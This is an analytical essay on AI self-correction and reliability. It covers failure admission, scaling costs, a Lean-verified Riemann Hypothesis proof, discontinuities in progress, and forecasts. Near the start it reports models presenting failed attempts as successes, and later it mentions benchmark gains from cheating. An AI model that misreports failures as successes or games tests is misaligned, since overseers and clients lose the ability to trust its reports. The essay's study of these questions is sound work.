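An unpredictable admission rate matters in practice. Suppose an agent gets 80 of every 100 sets of books right and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. If it admits 90% of its failures, an accountant has 22 sets to check, and 97% of the unflagged sets are correct. If it admits 26%, the accountant has nine sets to check, and 84% of the unflagged sets are correct. The agent would get the same benchmark score in both cases.

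A model can also present a failed attempt as a success, which is worse than silence. The share of failures presented this way ranged from 9% to 28% across the 20 small models, and from 2% to 59% across 19 retrainings of a 7-billion-parameter model.

The instability seems at least partly fixable. Feng and colleagues also trained models to use a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question." When the models had no rule for when to use it, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across retrainings. When a marker in the prompt determined its use, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Penalising models for drifting from their original behaviour on failed attempts made admissions much more consistent, but the 1.5-billion-parameter models then solved fewer problems. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and leading developers may well reward honesty directly, so we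 can infer little about the best current systems from the exact ranges.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts and votes

A trained model can also use extra compute on each task. Longer reasoning gives it more chances to go back and fix a problem, but its early errors remain in its context.

Repeated sampling starts each attempt from scratch. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of including at least one right answer, but the system still needs a way to identify it. Voting will often fail at this success rate, because a particular wrong answer may well be more common than the right one.

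A verifier can pick out rarer answers, within limits. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and e the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. If it accepts every right answer, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × e)

On a hard problem with p = 1%, if a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, only about half of the answers it accepts are right. If it wrongly accepts 0.01%, the share rises to 99%. Sampling more attempts doesn't change these shares and only makes the verifier more likely to accept something.

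### What each gain costs

In October 2025, Ord compared how much compute it takes to improve models through reinforcement learning and through inference. In the charts OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more. At this rate, ten times the reinforcement learning compute improves scores about as much as three times the inference compute. Ord roughly estimated that a gain as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

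Adding reinforcement learning nevertheless improved models at little cost at first, because developers started with so little of it. The table sets the cost of pretraining at 1. Each row uses ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before, which by Ord's rule gives about the same improvement each time.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
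| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

Ord thought that xAI had already reached the third row with Grok 4 and that the other leading developers were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap jump after GPT-5. He also argued that most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from letting models reason for much longer (about 30 times longer in one example), which customers pay for on every task.

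The extra reinforcement learning may still be worth its high price, because a developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. Moving from the third row to the fourth costs 9 units, while getting the same gain by tripling inference adds twice the existing inference bill. The extra reinforcement learning is therefore cheaper if that bill is more than 4.5 times the cost of pretraining. Sales at the leading developers have been growing fast enough to make a bill of that size increasingly likely.

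Ord's data are also limited, coming mostly from one kind of mathematics test and from OpenAI charts with unlabelled compute axes. His rule assumes that methods stay the same, but they have improved. The Epoch index has kept rising since GPT-5, so easy gains don't seem to have ended. But METR did not attribute Anthropic's recent acceleration to faster growth in training compute, so Ord may well be right about what compute alone can achieve.

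### Mathematics as the favourable case

Formal mathematics meets nearly all the conditions. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, rejects any step that doesn't follow, so it exposes errors immediately, and a failed attempt wastes only compute. In the formula for accepted answers, e is practically zero. So a model that almost always fails can still produce a result people can trust if someone pays for enough attempts.

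DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025 to tackle the harder case of proofs in ordinary language. It trained a model to grade proofs, starting from examples marked by human experts, and trained a further check on whether the flaws the grader reported were real. The prover was then rewarded partly for the proof and partly for assessing it accurately, so admitting a flaw earned more reward than falsely claiming success. This directly addresses the problem Feng and colleagues describe. With a lot of compute for repeated checking and revision, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students.

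In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), a blog article, OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day over a sign error. More worryingly, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. In such cases, Lean can check the proof correctly without verifying the paper's claim.

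A correct result may also have been published before. Novaknown reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them had appeared in earlier papers. We also can't calculate a success rate from the 722 manuscripts without knowing how many problems the model tried.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at the negative even integers. This implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's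 most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), that is likely more Lean code than people had ever written.

The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, independently certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day. The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly that statement, which rules out the fault in OpenAI's 38 files. Several proof checkers then accepted the whole argument. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument, provided that standard set theory is sound. The checkers all worked on an inert copy of the files so that hidden code couldn't interfere.

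Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo. Both used Anthropic's Claude Code to help run the checks, but the verdicts came from the proof checkers. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Six checkers accepted that too. It would now be unreasonable to doubt that the hypothesis is true. The checks also cover a broader version of it, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

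Who did what is much less certain, because the only account comes from Alpöge. He says he chose the approach, which builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and worked out a toy version. By his account, Claude then supplied crucial steps and "far outpaced me near the finish line". In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he concedes that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. In a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

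The amount of human work seems to vary from one result to another. An earlier paper on the zeta function, Claude (2026), lists the model as its sole author. According to a note, one person posed the problem and guided the work, and two others studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it.

The cost is also unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. The timeline in his note runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Six weeks is very short for a problem of this kind, but the timeline doesn't show how many machines were running or how many other famous problems Anthropic's models tried and failed to solve.

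The finished proof is a poor guide to how well Claude corrects itself. The original depends on almost 1.5 million definitions and lemmas. Even if each had only a one-in-a-million chance of hiding an error, there would be a 77% chance of at least one error. Lean removed that risk. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, and only those that pass the check survive. So Claude can repair its mistakes across an enormous project when exact feedback exposes them, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many it would have caught without that feedback.

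People are still a long way from checking the argument by reading it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to 13 other claims without proving any of them outright. In early December, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understood the proof. Mathematicians can trust a proof they don't understand because Lean checks it.

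### Beyond problems with a checker

Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports the same reasoning among researchers alarmed by the news.

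This is partly plausible, because much of AI research produces a measurable result, such as the speed of a training run. But an experiment can take weeks and a lot of compute, its result is noisy, and a higher score may not mean a better model. Lean, by contrast, checks proofs exactly and with fairly little time and compute. One separately written checker checked the whole Riemann proof in 28 minutes. OpenAI's agents, which routinely work on testable problems, still succeeded at only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing the code to run finished models.

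Most office work is even harder to check. Nothing in the revenue workbook will flag the misread column, and next year's actual revenue will test the forecast too late to help. The client's request may also be vague, so an agent could easily do flawless work on the wrong question. Even in a field as precise as mathematics, 13% of OpenAI's formal files stated the wrong theorem.

There are some signs of transfer. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a long manuscript, written without AI, with his own attempt at the hypothesis. People soon used AI to find possible problems in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. No program can check such a manuscript, so this is closer to ordinary reviewing. But the AI was checking someone else's work, human readers judged which objections were serious, and nobody has counted the false alarms.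 DeepSeekMath-V2 offers a better route, because developers could train graders for law or accounting as DeepSeek did for proofs. How well that would work depends on how much experts in those fields agree about what counts as a mistake.

### Is a different kind of model needed?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that scaling language models can't work because errors accumulate. His calculation assumes that each token the model writes may contain an error and that no error is ever repaired. Reasoning models do repair some of their errors, so the argument is wrong in that form. LeCun also argues that a model trained on text lacks a good internal picture of the world and so can't predict well what its actions will do. This objection is harder to dismiss, because such predictions would be a useful check where no outside check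 exists.

Marcus wants to combine neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules. The Riemann proof gives him some support, because Lean is such a system and the result would be worthless without it. But nobody had to build the rules into the model, and Claude learned to write for Lean much as a programmer does.

Sutskever's version bears most directly on self-correction. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. He thought models generalise much worse than people, and suspected that developers focus too much on benchmarks when choosing training tasks. He also said that people sense when a plan is going badly long before it fails, while a model rewarded only at the end gets no feedback until then. If he is right, more training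 of the same kind will keep producing models that excel at mathematics but make odd mistakes elsewhere. Many models are still poor at basic office tasks, according to the newsletter in which Kahn discusses the Riemann proof.

The case for scaling is that it keeps removing obstacles that looked fundamental. Rewarding right answers was enough to make checking and backtracking common, without changing the basic design. Intrinsic review lowered accuracy in 2023 but raised it in the newer models that Stav and colleagues tested. Tao, a careful sceptic, said 35 days before Alpöge's announcement that the Riemann Hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI", perhaps by 2050.

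But it isn't clear that scaling alone made the proof possible. Anthropic has not released the model that produced it, and outsiders can't tell how much the model's design or training differs from that of earlier models. According to Kahn, Anthropic did not let METR publish the company's own assessment of how much progress had come from fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs and how much from better training methods, which might have helped to settle this.

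## Would reliability arrive as a jump, and how likely is that?

Reliable self-correction probably won't arrive as a jump as large as those in histories of technology, but it could still seem sudden to its users. A company can't hand a type of job over to an agent until the agent gets nearly all such jobs right, so the way the company works may change little during years of steady improvement and then change a lot within a few months. It is hard to say how likely this is, because none of the well-known forecasts covers self-correction.

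### Years of progress at once

A useful measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies by a research group that studies how AI may develop. It expresses a discontinuity as the number of years of progress gained at once:

size in years = (new record − last record) / (earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between ten and 100 years, and large if it is 100 years or more.

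For a measure that grows exponentially, the same calculation uses doublings. Suppose the 80% time horizon on a firm's own work is 15 minutes and has been doubling every six months. Six months later, a new model reaches eight hours. That is five doublings, or 30 months of progress in six, so the jump is worth two years. The firm could go from delegating 15-minute tasks to delegating a full day's work, but the jump would still be far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. To meet that threshold, the new model would need a horizon of about 260 working years. The historical record therefore covers much larger jumps than the forecasters' scenario requires.

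Even those larger events are not especially rare. AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs, and found that 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve had a jump that was equal to a century or more and clearly departed from the earlier trend. About 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this larger kind.

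These rates are best read as upper limits because the researchers went looking for jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they started from about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. They found no ten-year jump in either of the survey's two AI trends, which were chess programs' ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, fell short of ten years, although there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

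The cause of the jumps is more useful here than their frequency. In 1919, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed could not affect the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Once they could, more than a decade of improvement in speed showed up in the record at once.

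Reliability could play the same role as range. An agent may get steadily better at building forecasts and writing memos, but these gains matter little while somebody still has to check every workbook for misread columns. Once misreadings are rare enough, all the other improvements start to matter. Grace thinks anyone watching the underlying trends could have predicted a later jump of the same kind, from bombers to intercontinental missiles. If the comparison holds, a sudden change in the use of agents need not be a surprise.

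A jump on one measure may also leave a closely related one unchanged. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried short messages much faster than any ship, but took 16 hours to send 98 words. A letter of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by sea. An agent could likewise become very reliable at short, standard jobs and remain poor at long, unusual ones.

Grace also found that jumps often mark the start of faster growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, the most important thing to learn about a surprisingly good model is whether its successors continue at the new pace.

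### Emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. As models grow, performance stays close to random guessing, then rises steeply at a size that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models.

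Arithmetic is the best-known example. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of short sums, mostly three-digit addition and subtraction, until the model reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. An example more directly related to self-correction is a model from Anthropic that proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Its estimates were better than those from standard methods only in the largest version, with 52 billion parameters.

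Wei and colleagues also describe a test in which models had to tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had proposed. This is a good precedent for expecting more scaling to remove a weakness that looks fundamental, though we can't infer from one success how often such weaknesses disappear.

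Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation for many of the jumps. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, it gets an answer of L digits entirely right with a probability of about

p^L

As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a perfect five-digit answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The underlying skill has improved evenly, but a test that gives no credit for four digits out of five makes most of the progress appear at the end. (This is the same arithmetic that makes long tasks so sensitive to small errors.)

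The researchers tested the idea by rescoring the same GPT-3 answers. When they counted wrong digits instead of fully correct answers, the sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. They also added many more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance, which earlier tests had been too short to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also took image-processing networks that improved smoothly and made an ability appear suddenly by setting a strict pass mark.

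This is strong evidence that the scoring produced many of the reported jumps, but it doesn't explain all of them. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of transliteration from a phonetic alphabet, where a smoother measure of error still has a large kink. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* quotes Alex Tamkin, then at Anthropic, who also thought some jumps remain under continuous measures. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities are not real, and say that models may have real ones.

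*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews evidence that training runs differing only in their random starting points can split into two groups, one that acquires a skill and one that does not. If 20% of runs acquire the skill at one model size and 60% do at the next, the average rises smoothly, but each model either has the skill or lacks it. A developer that can afford only one large run would then see either a jump or no change, partly by luck. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

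### Customers also score all or nothing

Whether the jumps are real in Schaeffer and colleagues' sense matters less for self-correction than it may seem. Wei replies that people who ask for 15 + 23 want 38 and have no use for 37. The same goes for a client who wants correct accounts. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no study that had tested whether people judge results by a threshold. In much paid work, the consequences of failure set the threshold, whatever people prefer.

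Suppose a firm has a task that takes an employee eight hours, or 480 one-minute steps. Handing it to an agent saves $400, but each unnoticed failure costs $4,000. The agent improves steadily, with its risk of a fatal error at each step halving every six months.

| Fatal errors per step | Tasks completed | Gain per task if the firm delegates it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 38% | −$2,100 |
| 0.1% | 62% | −$1,100 |
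| 0.05% | 79% | −$450 |
| 0.025% | 89% | −$50 |
| 0.0125% | 94% | +$170 |
| 0.00625% | 97% | +$280 |

The firm delegates none of these tasks for two years and then delegates all of them, although nothing unusual happens to the agent between the fourth and fifth rows. Someone who saw only the firm's use of AI would report a breakthrough.

The financial gain grows more smoothly than usage, because the gain per task starts near zero at the break-even point (a 90% success rate) and then climbs towards $400. Break-even points also differ between tasks. A firm that can test the result cheaply would delegate much earlier, while a hospital might wait for several more halvings. Across thousands of kinds of work, these separate jumps would add up to a more gradual rise. The whole economy would change suddenly only if a lot of valuable work had similar break-even points, or if the agents improved very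 quickly.

In principle, developers could see such a change coming by tracking the rate of uncorrected errors, which falls steadily in the example while the firm is still delegating nothing. Wei was doubtful, saying he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth measure could predict when an all-or-nothing score would rise. Berti and colleagues list several methods that researchers have since proposed for making such predictions. But Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues had not shown how to predict which measures would improve abruptly, or when.

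### The step to Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent candidate for a jump is the step from Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic's chart shows the score on AECI, its in-house index, rising from about 153 to about 161. At the earlier rate of progress, that rise would have taken about six months.

Forecasting AI Futures derived its figure of more than eight months from Anthropic's own fitted trends. If the trend line bends at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, 4.28 times as fast, so two months at the new rate equal about 8.6 months at the old one. But the steeper part of that line depends on Mythos Preview alone. If the line bends one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, growth becomes only 1.86 times as fast. The eight-month figure is therefore fragile, and its author more or less accepts this,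 calling Mythos Preview a likely outlier.

A better estimate comes from Anthropic's technical document for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, which places Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. At that rate, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. This is a large step for a single model in a fast-moving field, but it is about a twenty-fourth of the smallest discontinuity AI Impacts would count.

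Sceptics objected that Mythos Preview was not ahead of trend. Todd reports outside estimates that put it at about 161 on Epoch's public index, roughly in line with the faster trend since 2024. A reader's comment on Todd's article points out that this figure is Anthropic's own scores converted to Epoch's scale, so it is not an independent measurement. Mythos Preview was well above trend when compared with Anthropic's earlier models, but close to trend when compared with the best models from all companies. Both can be true if Anthropic had been behind its rivals and caught up.

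Todd says the result could be due to catching up or to chance, since one model is little evidence of a trend. He also suspects an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large, and a company can't make its models five times larger every two months. He thinks it less likely that the model had learned general skills for long tasks, or that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research enough to show in the results. Anthropic attributed the improvement to human research, without giving details.

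Some Anthropic researchers did see a difference in kind between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In an internal survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. The sample is tiny, however, and Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if respondents discussed their answers further.

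If Mythos Preview had begun a much faster trend, later models should have stayed well above the old trend line. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only one point above it. This is weak evidence against a lasting change, because nine days is too short for Mythos Preview to have helped build Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.7 was the less capable model. By the autumn, METR estimated that AECI had risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, while Epoch's public index had kept rising at its steady pace. The evidence fits a moderate speed-up in Anthropic's progress better than one big jump in the spring.

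Very little of this is about reliability. In spring 2026, Todd suggested that a good test would be whether Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was near six hours, compared with about one hour for Opus 4.6. He also estimated its 50% horizon at around 40 hours. METR could establish only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, which is consistent with either a jump or steady growth. A trend that started at Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubled every four and a half months would have reached 16 hours by April. Todd's estimate of 40 hours and the estimate of 87 from Forecasting AI Futures also start from the same index score, which shows how unreliable such conversions are for horizons this long. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the 80% horizon hardly moved over the same months, but those results are for OpenAI's models and don't rule out a larger improvement at Anthropic.

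### Do horizons grow faster than exponentially?

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, with each doubling coming sooner than the last. In Todd's summary of the reasoning, an agent that can work for several weeks has already learned to plan, track its progress and correct its errors. A job of several months needs much the same skills, so going from weeks to months should take less new learning than going from minutes to hours did.

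Small, repeated reductions in the doubling time eventually have a very large effect. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings then stays below 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

| Time horizon | Months at a constant doubling time | Months if each doubling is 10% quicker |
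|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (one working month) | 13 | 12 |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 28 | 21 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 41 | 26 |
| 200,000 hours (100 working years) | 54 | 30 |
| No limit | Never | 40 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the dispute is hard to settle early. After a year the two paths are about a month apart, which is well within the error of METR's measurements. By the time the paths clearly separate, the tasks are too long for anyone to test.

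The repair model explains why such growth is possible. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of those mistakes. If the share it repairs rises by two percentage points a year, the length of task it completes half the time rises from 690 steps to 863, 1,150, 1,725 and 3,450, and has no limit in the fifth year, when the agent repairs every mistake. If the share it misses halves each year instead, the length only doubles annually. The argument therefore depends on whether the agent learns to repair the last few per cent of its mistakes as quickly as it did the earlier ones. That seems doubtful, because the mistakes that survive longest are probably those the agent is worst at detecting.

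A reader of Todd's article makes a different objection, that longer jobs need new skills, such as judging which early decisions will be hard to reverse. A junior programmer who can finish a large feature alone in a few weeks can't necessarily plan and lead a project that will take years. The comparison isn't exact, since a junior programmer also lacks much knowledge that a model may already have, but it still makes the central premise of the AI Futures argument look much less obvious. Zhao's results fit the objection too, because they would also arise if longer tasks were harder per minute.

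*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, predicts a slowdown rather than an acceleration. It attributes the recent doubling time of about three and a half months to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. Like Ord, its author expects that growth to become too expensive to sustain, which would return the doubling time to about seven months during 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times as long as two years at the slower pace. Epoch's index showed no slowdown by September 2026, but by then METR's series had run out of tasks that could test the prediction.

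According to comments below the post, the 50% and 80% horizons had grown in step for years, but after OpenAI's o3 the 80% horizon seemed to return to its older, slower pace while the 50% horizon kept climbing steeply. This is awkward for the optimists, because if agents were learning to repair their errors in general, the 80% horizon should have grown at least in proportion to the 50% horizon. One commenter suggests that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures, and another says that some METR staff thought so too. If so, agents had improved less than the headlines implied. Either way, these data showed no sign that reliability was starting to improve faster than the 50% horizon.

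### What the forecasts ask

Published forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they ask about different things.

The AI Futures Project models when AI could take over AI research. Its April 2026 update, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for time horizons. According to Todd, the model with Kokotajlo's preferred settings gave about two years from the spring of 2026 to takeoff, the point at which AI's help with its own development makes progress much faster. The date depends heavily on the horizon trend. When Forecasting AI Futures put a doubling time of two months into the model, AI could do all AI research by the middle of 2027. With a doubling time of one month, it could do so by the beginning of 2027. Because growth in horizons is an input to the model, its results aren't independent evidence that horizons will grow faster.

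The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks its expert panel about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions. Because the definition covers every such occupation, a single one in which AI fell short would be enough to delay the date by years. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

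Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, has two well-known questions. The easier one asks when a single system will pass a fairly weak Turing test, do well on a test of ambiguous pronouns and on school mathematics, and learn an old video game quickly. In July 2026 the forecast was August 2028. The harder question adds a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners, strong results on exams and programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. Its forecast was October 2032. A system could satisfy either question and still be unable to keep a client's books for a month without supervision, and a system that kept the books perfectly could still fail the harder question because it couldn't assemble the model car.

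Other bodies describe possible paths without giving a date. The International AI Safety Report, which international experts write for governments, treats anything from a slowdown to a sharp acceleration by 2030 as plausible, and the OECD's scenarios to 2030 cover a similar range. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, has been a little more definite. In a Guardian interview quoted in Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, he saw "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" because of some unforeseen difficulty, but called stalling an unlikely, minority scenario. He gave no percentage and named no measure, so his forecast is hard to test.

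None of these forecasts gives a probability for reliable self-correction, so combining them would not give one either. AI could take over much of AI research while people or test programs still caught its errors. General progress could also slow while reliability improved, if developers shifted effort from solving harder problems to reducing mistakes.

### A forecast that would ask about self-correction

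The following question would ask about it directly. By 31 December 2028, will an AI system repair at least 95% of its own serious errors on tasks that take skilled people at least a day, without outside help? It would resolve as "yes" if an organisation independent of the developer publishes a test that meets these conditions:

- The system attempts at least 200 unpublished tasks, each of which took skilled people between eight and 40 hours. No more than half are in software or mathematics.
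- The system has the files and tools that a human worker would have, but no answer key, no tests written for the task and no hint that anything is wrong.
- Experts study the full record of each run and mark every error that would have made the final work unacceptable. They find at least 300 in total.
- The system repairs at least 95% of these errors before it hands over the work. If it spoils something correct while reviewing, that counts as a new error.
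- At least 80% of the finished tasks pass a review by experts who don't know whether a person or a machine did them.

If the best qualifying test falls short, the answer is "no". If nobody runs a qualifying test, the question should be cancelled, because untested systems may still have the ability.

The errors have to be the system's own, since models that recognise planted errors often miss natural ones. The experts have to count repairs as well as successes, because an agent can also succeed more often by making fewer mistakes to begin with. With 300 errors, a measured repair rate of 95% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The full record is probably the hardest condition to arrange. Reasoning models fix many mistakes in their reasoning before they answer, and developers usually hide that reasoning from outsiders, so at least one company would have to show it to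 the testers.

A probability of about 20% for a "yes" seems reasonable, though it is little better than a guess. On OpenAI's research tasks, the implied 80% horizon in October 2026 was about 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours by the end of 2028 would take almost five doublings in 26 months, or one about every five months, and the longer tasks in the test would require a faster pace. Horizons have grown that quickly for two years on METR's tidier tasks but not on OpenAI's own work, so a "yes" would require a clear break from the record on that work.

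## What evidence would show that a break had happened?

The best evidence of a break would be a large and lasting rise in the length of tasks that AI completes at least 80% of the time, along with a sharp fall in how often people have to step in. Either could mislead on its own, because a model's score can rise if it cheated or if testers changed the software around it, and people may step in less because they have stopped checking.

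The forecast question proposed above would settle whether a break had happened, but the test is so demanding that perhaps nobody will ever run it. The measures in this table are more practical. The third column gives judgements of how large a change would be hard to explain away.

| Measure | Latest value | What would count as a break | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the 80% to the 50% time horizon | 0.09 (Claude Opus 4.5), at most 0.19 (Claude Mythos Preview) | About 0.3, while the 80% horizon also rises | Fewer slips on very short tasks, or worse results on long ones |
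| 80% time horizon | About 3 hours on METR's tasks, about 16 minutes on OpenAI's | Four times the trend on METR's tasks, or two hours within a year on OpenAI's | Cheating, or a change of software |
| Success on all eight tries at a task | Under 25% in 2024 (GPT-4o, retail service) | Over 90% on unseen tasks | Easy or memorised tasks |
| Unprompted repair of planted errors | No good figure for leading models on long tasks | 95%, with false alarms in under 1% of clean runs | Planted errors that are easier to spot than natural ones |
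| Success when the task length doubles | Falls from 46% to 35% (OpenAI's research tasks) | Falls from 90% to no less than 88% | Long tasks that are really many short ones |
| Successful tasks that needed human help | Over half (OpenAI's 4–8 hour tasks) | Under 5%, with independent audits | Less checking, or easier jobs |
| Office work that clients accept uncorrected | No dependable overall figure | 95% across several occupations | Tidy tasks and lenient marking |

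### The 80% and 50% horizons

METR calculates both horizons from a single curve fitted to a model's results. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the relation between them as

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the curve. The ratio of the two horizons therefore depends only on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the hazard were constant, the ratio would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32. Claude Opus 4.5's horizons of 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes give a ratio of 0.09. METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview are 3 hours 6 minutes and at least 16 hours, so its ratio is at most 0.19.

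Differences between tasks can greatly lower the ratio. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on most tasks but always fails at one kind, which makes up 15% of tasks at every length. Its 50% horizon is then about 7.7 hours and its 80% horizon only 52 minutes, a ratio of 0.11. Random errors also lower the ratio if they are as common in short tasks as in long ones. If the same agent had a ten-hour half-life on all tasks, but random errors spoiled 5% of its attempts at every length, the ratio would be 0.27.

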